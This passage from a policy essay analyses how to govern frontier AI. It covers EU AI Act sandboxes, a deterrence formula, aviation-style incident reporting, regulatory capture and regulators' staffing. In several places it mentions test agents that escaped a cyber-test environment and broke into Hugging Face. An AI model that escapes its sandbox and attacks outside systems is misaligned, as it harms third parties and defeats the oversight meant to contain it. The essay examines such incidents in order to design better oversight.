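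The plan would need to specify in advance which events would return the model to the previous stage, such as one confirmed attack on an outside system. Otherwise, as a launch date approached, the developer could explain away each incident.

The AI Act has no procedure for this. If European firms were among the fifty, the model would probably already be on the EU market and all the usual duties would apply, without a sandbox's protection from fines. Legislators could extend that protection to failures that occur within an agreed plan and that the developer reports promptly. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, since a fine does little to prevent a catastrophe anyway. The authority should keep its power to stop the trial, and victims should still be able to sue.

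Vetted users are also an unrepresentative sample. Security firms will find different problems than teenagers or lonely people would, so this kind of release is better for studying cyberattacks than for studying emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### What regulators can learn from tests

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) distinguishes a regulatory sandbox, which offers legal advice and supervision, from a *technical sandbox*, an environment for measuring properties such as accuracy, robustness and security. A regulatory sandbox doesn't necessarily have good testing equipment, and a company can use a technical sandbox without a regulator present.

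The bathtub in the title is a diagram from the sociologist James Coleman. Rules come down from the top to individual companies, which change what they do, and evidence about the results goes back up. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues divide the AI Act's participants into three levels:

- At the *micro* level, companies build and test AI systems.
- At the *meso* level, national authorities, the AI Office and others explain and enforce the rules, and combine the evidence from many companies.
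- At the *macro* level, the Commission adapts the rules.

One proposal is that technical sandboxes should supply the evidence at the level of individual companies, whether a company is assessing itself, taking part in a regulatory sandbox or having an outside body certify its product. One company's experience is rarely enough to justify changing a rule, so the tests have to be consistent enough for an authority to combine the results. Suppose ten recruitment tools all fail the same bias test because the law's wording led their developers to measure the wrong thing. An authority could then see that the wording was at fault. If each company had used its own test, the authority would have no common measure for comparing the results.

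This is a theoretical model, so it doesn't show that sandboxes have improved any rules. It does identify a real gap, because the rest of Europe can learn little from Spain's 11 systems unless other countries run comparable tests. Combining the evidence should be easier for frontier models if developers run the same tests, because there are only a handful of developers and one team at the AI Office could read all their reports.

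In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation to member states on regulatory sandboxes in all fields. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Its success will depend on whether officials use trial results to revise the rules after participants have left the sandboxes.

### Evidence from British finance

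The best evidence on sandboxes comes from financial technology. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since copied the idea, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. The FCA admits firms in groups and lets them test products on real customers under supervision.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether joining the FCA's regulatory sandbox helped firms raise money. It compares participants with similar firms that never entered, and firms in earlier groups with firms in later groups that had not yet entered. The FCA had selected both sets of firms in the second comparison, so any difference in funding between them is less likely to result from the FCA picking the most promising applicants.

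After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 percent more capital than firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. Cornelli and colleagues attribute this to investors knowing more about the firms and to the firms facing lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty.

These results support the claim that sandboxes help young companies, but they concern funding, not safety. A firm could raise more money and still treat its customers badly. To study safety, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses or accidents between sandbox participants and similar firms outside the sandbox. Frontier developers also attract investors much more easily than a new payments company does, so the benefit Cornelli and colleagues measured matters least to them.

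### Objections to sandboxes

The British results also give some support to the common criticism that a sandbox works as a seal of approval. If investors trust a firm more because a regulator admitted it, customers may do the same, even though admission shows only that the firm met the entry criteria. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing exit reports that include failures. Brookings praises the UK's data protection regulator for publishing reports detailed enough for other companies to learn from. Under the AI Act, however, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company with bad results has a strong incentive to refuse. Publication should be a condition of entry, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

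Sandboxes also give the chosen companies privileged access to officials. Spain's sandbox received four times as many applications as it had systems that finished, and the other applicants got no comparable individual help. Publishing the technical guides was a good response because it gave every company some of the benefit. Giving smaller firms priority also keeps the largest companies from taking all the places. Staged release tends to favor large companies, because developers often vet large, well-known customers first. If a government helps choose who gets early access to a powerful tool, as Washington did when Mythos 5 returned, it should publish the criteria and let others apply.

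Marcelin warns that national authorities will have different resources and that developers might choose the least strict sandbox. *Article 58* requires the European Commission to set common rules on selection, plans and exit reports. These should help, but they can't make up for a shortage of engineers at an authority. A single sandbox at the AI Office would avoid this problem for the systems the office supervises.

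A broader complaint is that experiments make the law itself unstable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" at a time when experts are warning of catastrophic risks. This criticism is too harsh on sandboxes, because a trial with a few employers leaves the rules unchanged for everyone else. It better fits the AI Act as a whole, which legislators amended substantially before many of its main duties took effect.

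### When the help comes late

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to its recitals, this was because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before detailed guidance was available.

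The Code of Practice for frontier developers was also late, but it was published in July 2025, about three weeks before their duties began on schedule.

Critics can reasonably call the deferral a favour to industry presented as support. Companies had campaigned for a postponement, and people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection. But the deferral did respond to a real problem, because the standards were unfinished. Legislators could instead have started the duties on time and protected companies that made a documented, good-faith effort from fines, much as a sandbox does. Companies would then have paid for some work twice, before and after the standards appeared, but the public would have had some protection in the meantime.

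The deferral also gives a company with a doubtful product a reason to launch it before the new date and then avoid improving it much. According to The Legal 500, a high-risk system launched before that date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin, to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale. Sandboxes may come too late to help much. If a member state opens one on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and takes the full three months to answer its first applicant, the trial can start in early November, a month before the recruitment software has to comply.

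## How the four functions help and hinder one another

Late guidance harms the authority as well as the companies. Officials who haven't settled what counts as an adequate check for bias will struggle to prove that a recruitment tool's check was inadequate. A weakness in one function often weakens the others in this way, and the condition for deterrence, p × F > G, helps to show by how much. Here F is the penalty, G is the gain from a breach, and p is the chance of paying the penalty.

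A developer pays only if three things happen in turn, so

p = r × v × s

Here r is the chance that a breach comes to light, v is the chance that an authority then proves it, and s is the chance that a proven breach leads to a sanction. Visibility raises r, verification raises v and enforcement raises s. Nobody knows the real values for frontier AI, so the figures in these calculations are illustrative. The calculations assume a developer that cares only about money and knows r, v and s.

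Suppose half of all breaches come to light, the authority can prove 60 percent of those, and it sanctions 30 percent of the breaches it proves. Then p, the chance that a breach is sanctioned, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.09. A fine of $600 million, the European maximum for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, has an expected cost of $54 million. A developer that could earn $90 million by skipping a month of safety tests would skip them.

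If r, v or s is zero, p is zero too, and the fine deters nothing. A regulator with excellent laboratories and the power to impose huge fines has no effect on a breach it never hears about. An institute that finds a serious flaw has little effect if no agency can act on the finding, although the developer may still fear bad publicity, which the formula leaves out.

The weakest stage is usually the best place to spend effort. In this example, raising s by 0.1 adds $18 million to the expected cost of a breach. The same increase adds $10.8 million for r and $9 million for v. But the improvements may not be equally difficult. Sanctioning more of the proven breaches may take little more than political will, while proving more breaches may require tests that don't exist yet.

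Enabling lowers G, the other side of the condition. If clear guidance and a free test suite cut the month of testing to two weeks, the developer would gain only about $45 million by skipping it. That is less than $54 million, so the developer would comply even though the fine and the chance of paying it are unchanged. Clear guidance also makes breaches easier to prove. Enabling helps much less when the gain comes from beating a rival to market by a year.

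### When a larger fine hides more

Suppose legislators double the fine to $1.2 billion, and developers react by keeping fewer logs and discussing incidents only by phone. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, p falls to 0.036 and the expected fine drops from $54 million to $43.2 million. The break-even value of r is 0.25, so doubling the fine lowers the expected fine only if more than half of the breaches that used to come to light now stay hidden.

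This calculation assumes that hiding leaves v and s unchanged, costs nothing and brings no penalty of its own. The last two assumptions are unrealistic. Suppose hiding costs the developer $50 million because engineers work more slowly without proper logs. Under the old fine, hiding would have saved only $32.4 million in expected fines, so it wasn't worthwhile. Under the new one, it saves $64.8 million, so the developer starts hiding. But the total expected cost of the breach rises from $54 million to $93.2 million. A company that calculates this carefully therefore has less reason to break the rules after the increase, even though its expected fine is smaller.

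However, the authority now learns of 20 percent of breaches instead of 50 percent, so it can warn other developers about fewer problems. The breaches it misses include accidents that no fine could have prevented. Employees also don't always weigh the same risks as their company. An engineer who fears blame can delete an embarrassing log at almost no personal risk.

Authorities can also punish concealment. If the authority added an extra fine whenever it sanctioned a hidden breach, that fine would have to exceed about $410 million to make openness cheaper in this example. EU law already allows fines for misleading answers and for failing to report a serious incident. Such rules work best against a developer that knows what happened, but they also give developers some reason not to find out.

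### What pilots get for reporting

American aviation has rewarded people who report their own mistakes since 1975. In April that year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and punishes pilots, started a voluntary reporting programme. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more if they could stay anonymous. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

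Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the altitude a controller assigned her and reports it to NASA. NASA stamps the strip of the form with her name on it, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her. NASA employs mechanics, retired controllers, and active and retired pilots as analysts, so they know the work. The FAA doesn't ask for the report and may not use it to punish her.

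The FAA may still learn about the mistake from radar or from the controller. It can then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she lacks the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years;
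- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA leaves the names in when it passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Filing with the programme doesn't replace any report that other rules require. According to the FAA, nobody has breached a reporter's confidentiality while NASA has managed the programme. That record probably matters as much as the waiver, because thousands of pilots could stop reporting after a single leak.

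### Would it work for AI companies?

Unlike pilots, who fear losing their licences, AI engineers don't need a licence and are more likely to fear dismissal. Whistleblower law therefore helps them more than a waiver of fines would, because the company faces the fines. The FAA's separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, for airlines and other aviation businesses, is a closer model for AI companies. A company can avoid a civil penalty if it promptly discloses an inadvertent violation, generally before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and carries out a lasting fix.

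Reports would be hard to anonymize with so few developers. For example, a report that agents had escaped from a cyber test and broken into a model-sharing platform would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news.

The exclusion of accidents would transfer fairly well to AI. An AI waiver wouldn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which had a victim, but it would cover a case where an agent reached the open internet and did no damage. SB 53 leaves out most near misses like that, so a waiver could give regulators information they now lack.

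The ten-day limit is also useful because it can start when the reporter *should have known* about the incident. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, which would have given it until 30 July to report. If an authority could show that proper monitoring would have revealed the attack by 13 July, the deadline would have been 23 July. A developer then couldn't gain time by monitoring its tests poorly.

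The five-year condition is too strict for a company that runs thousands of tests. After a single finding against it, the company would have no incentive to report again until the 2030s. It would be better to refuse the waiver to a company that repeats a failure it has promised to fix. "Inadvertent" also needs a definition. OpenAI presumably didn't intend the attack, but California alleges that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and a waiver shouldn't cover that.

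The most serious obstacle is that no single authority can promise AI companies much protection from penalties. The FAA controls most of the penalties that a pilot worries about, whereas a waiver from the AI Office wouldn't bind California's attorney general. Companies already have a similar worry about regulatory sandboxes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues mention fears that taking part won't protect a company from sanctions under other EU laws, such as medical device law.

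A limited version is still worth trying. An authority could waive fines for promptly reported near misses but keep its power to order repairs, and victims could still sue. This would weaken deterrence only a little, because a company that skipped tests on purpose would remain liable. Reports should go first to a body that can't punish anyone, such as the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, CAISI. In the EU, by contrast, serious incident reports go to the AI Office, which also prepares enforcement.

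### Secrecy and outside checks

NASA can publish findings from pilots' reports because they seldom help anyone do harm, but a report on how a model breaks into computers might. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, so security may not have been the only motive.

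Withholding an attack method protects people, but if officials also withhold their conclusions, outsiders can't tell a careful test from a careless one, or notice that someone has softened a result. Secrecy may help visibility, since developers will share more with a body that keeps information confidential, but it makes verification harder to trust. As a compromise, a second body with security clearances, such as the Government Accountability Office, could repeat some of the tests and publish only whether it agreed.

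Confidentiality also makes it harder to oversee the regulator. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials describe an earlier briefing, but it was confidential, so outsiders can't check this. The Commission could publish the date it received each incident report, perhaps with a delay of a few months, without revealing the contents.

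### Advising a company and then judging it

The AI Office has separate units for compliance, safety and innovation policy, according to the European Commission's organisation chart. The Omnibus also gave the office its own regulatory sandbox. One official could therefore tell a developer that its chatbot's safeguards look adequate, and a colleague could later have to decide whether those safeguards broke the law.

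Mondaq's *Zooming In On AI* warned in 2025 that this dual role could affect the Office's impartiality. The Office might go easy on a company to avoid embarrassing its own advisers. It is just as likely that a company will ask only safe questions because it knows the Office can punish it.

The Office's place in government makes this harder to fix. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that it is part of a Commission department and has no legal independence. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because critics thought that promotion had weakened regulation. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety work. The comparison fits the AI Office's promotion of European AI better than its compliance advice, since helping a company to comply also serves safety.

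The Office could keep advisers out of investigations of the companies they advise, and put all advice in writing. That would protect both sides, but investigators would lose the benefit of what the advisers know. Another authority could also sit in on sandbox trials. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that the EU's data protection bodies objected in January that the proposed sandbox rules didn't explicitly require a data protection authority to take part when a trial involves personal data. It adds that questions remain about how these authorities will work with the Office.

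### Depending on the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the companies for so much that they start to see problems as the companies do.

Regulators depend on AI companies partly for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far below what leading AI companies pay. The safety unit's early recruits included someone from Google. In the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that he wants specialists to join the government for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A specialist who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason not to anger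 potential employers, but she may also know from experience which tests a company is tempted to skip. Banning such recruits would deprive regulators of this knowledge, so it is better to keep them off cases that involve a former employer.

Testers who need a developer's invitation to examine a model may not be invited again if they criticise the developer. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. British and American testers also rely on such invitations. The EU's legal right to evaluate models largely removes this problem once a model is on the market.

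Even an experienced regulator can go wrong, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In its final report in 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that some of those employees had failed to tell the FAA about safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. AI regulators have far fewer engineers than the FAA and depend even more on the companies' knowledge.

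There is little direct evidence of capture at the AI bodies so far. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the American centre's power, which it could have done because it wanted either a friendly tester or a competent one. The clearer interference came from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Rules that protect a regulator only from companies would not have prevented his removal.

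### One body or several

When one body carries out all these functions, information doesn't get lost between agencies. The EU uses this arrangement for general-purpose models, so the people at its AI Office who read an incident report can also arrange an evaluation and prepare a fine. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the arrangement also avoids the fragmentation of European privacy law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and inconsistently. But if political pressure or poor leadership weakens the Office, it weakens every function at once.

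Separating the tester from the enforcer protects the tester's candour, as in aviation, where the NTSB can't punish airlines or the FAA and criticises both. The danger is that nobody acts on what the tester finds. According to Transformer, the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline in June, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision, and nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Separation therefore adds another factor to the formula, the share of the tester's findings that the enforcer acts on. If that share is half, the expected cost falls from $54 million to $27 million.

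The UK institute has no more legal power than the American centre, but it seems to have more influence. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the American centre found. Influence that rests on personal connections can disappear after an election, but a legal duty to reply to recommendations would last longer. For example, US law gives the Transportation Department 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing, although the department can reject the recommendation.

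In Illinois, private auditors will check developers and the attorney general will be able to sue. Because developers pay the auditors, the state avoids the cost of a large technical staff. But the auditors have conflicts of interest, and a state without engineers can't recognise a bad audit. McKernon and colleagues would have governments run a model registry with very little outsourcing. It makes sense for governments to handle records and sanctions themselves too, and to use private firms for testing, where the workload rises and falls with each release.

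A separate testing institute whose findings the enforcer must respond to seems best for a government starting from nothing. The EU already has a single body for both jobs, and splitting it now would divide a small staff.

### How many people do the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, with 34 in its compliance unit and 38 in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units combined, and Pisonero Hernández quotes an earlier reply in which Virkkunen said the safety unit had more than 40. The differences are small enough that they could reflect ordinary turnover.

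McNeil described 38 extra people as joining in July, but their posts had not yet been through the EU's budget procedure. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts, and Politis expects about 40 to open during 2027.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, about half of them in compliance and safety | No separate figure reported | About 40 more posts in 2027 |
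| CAISSI (US) | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10 million | $20 million in a House bill |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than three times CAISSI's | About six to eight times CAISSI's | No figure reported |

If a thorough investigation takes six people a year, the 34 compliance staff could run five at once, with four people left for everything else. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk group, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With the new posts, the two units would have about 110.

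The American centre has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop. At $250,000 per specialist, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would double the centre's funding, but he thinks it needs about $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the work would cost. Transformer estimates that the centre's British counterpart has almost six times its budget, while the Associated Press estimates about eight times.

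### Europe's missing national authorities

National authorities in the EU supervise most of the products that other companies build on frontier models, such as recruitment software, but not the models themselves. Every member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025.

In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 EU countries had a contact point on the Commission's list. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight in April, and the choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain awaited final national adoption. By November 2026, 11 countries had finished naming their authorities, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Of the other 16, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority, and ten had made only provisional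 decisions.

When a government is late in setting up a national AI authority, visibility suffers first. Someone in Vienna who thinks an employer's software breaks the AI Act has no national AI authority to tell. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the governments that are late.

Estonia's digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, blames the delay there partly on the EU's changes to the law. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that she would prefer a single authority for the whole EU. That would help a small country that can't easily hire specialists, but it would also give an already understaffed Office many more products to supervise.

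### What should come first

With so few people, governments have to decide what to build first. McKernon and colleagues would begin with a registry. They point out that in other industries, registration often makes legal action possible. A registered company has to name someone who can accept legal papers, so the authorities know whom to sue. A registry of models would also show which ones a new rule would cover.

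The staged formula supports them when visibility is the weakest stage. If r is only 0.1, and v and s are still 0.6 and 0.3, a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $10.8 million. Raising s by 0.3 would add another $10.8 million, while raising r by 0.3 instead would add $32.4 million.

Critics of delay reply that companies and governments learn from what an authority does at the start. Touzet told Soares that the Commission's conduct in its first six months of enforcement would probably shape companies' expectations long afterwards, and she wanted it to use its powers "actively and early". A Commission official spoke instead of "constructive dialogue". In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 civil society groups made a similar complaint about the overdue national authorities. According to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*, the groups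 thought the Commission's lack of response had encouraged governments to hesitate.

Christoph finds some support for early action in the Digital Services Act. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he believes they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously, though he doesn't measure this effect. Four months after the Commission's AI powers began, it had not announced any proceedings against a developer.

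The two positions are closer than they seem. McKernon and colleagues want to fine developers a percentage of their turnover for failing to register, so their plan needs sanctions from the first day. Touzet wants the powers to be used actively, which could begin with information requests and evaluations. Both positions are compatible with punishing missing information early and leaving harder questions, such as whether a company's cybersecurity is adequate, until the authority has more evidence. An imminent danger would be an exception, because the Commission can order interim measures without waiting.

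Missing information is also the easiest breach to prove. If a company that received the August questions on copyright still has no training summary for a model it released after August 2025, the Commission could open its first case by showing that the summary doesn't exist.
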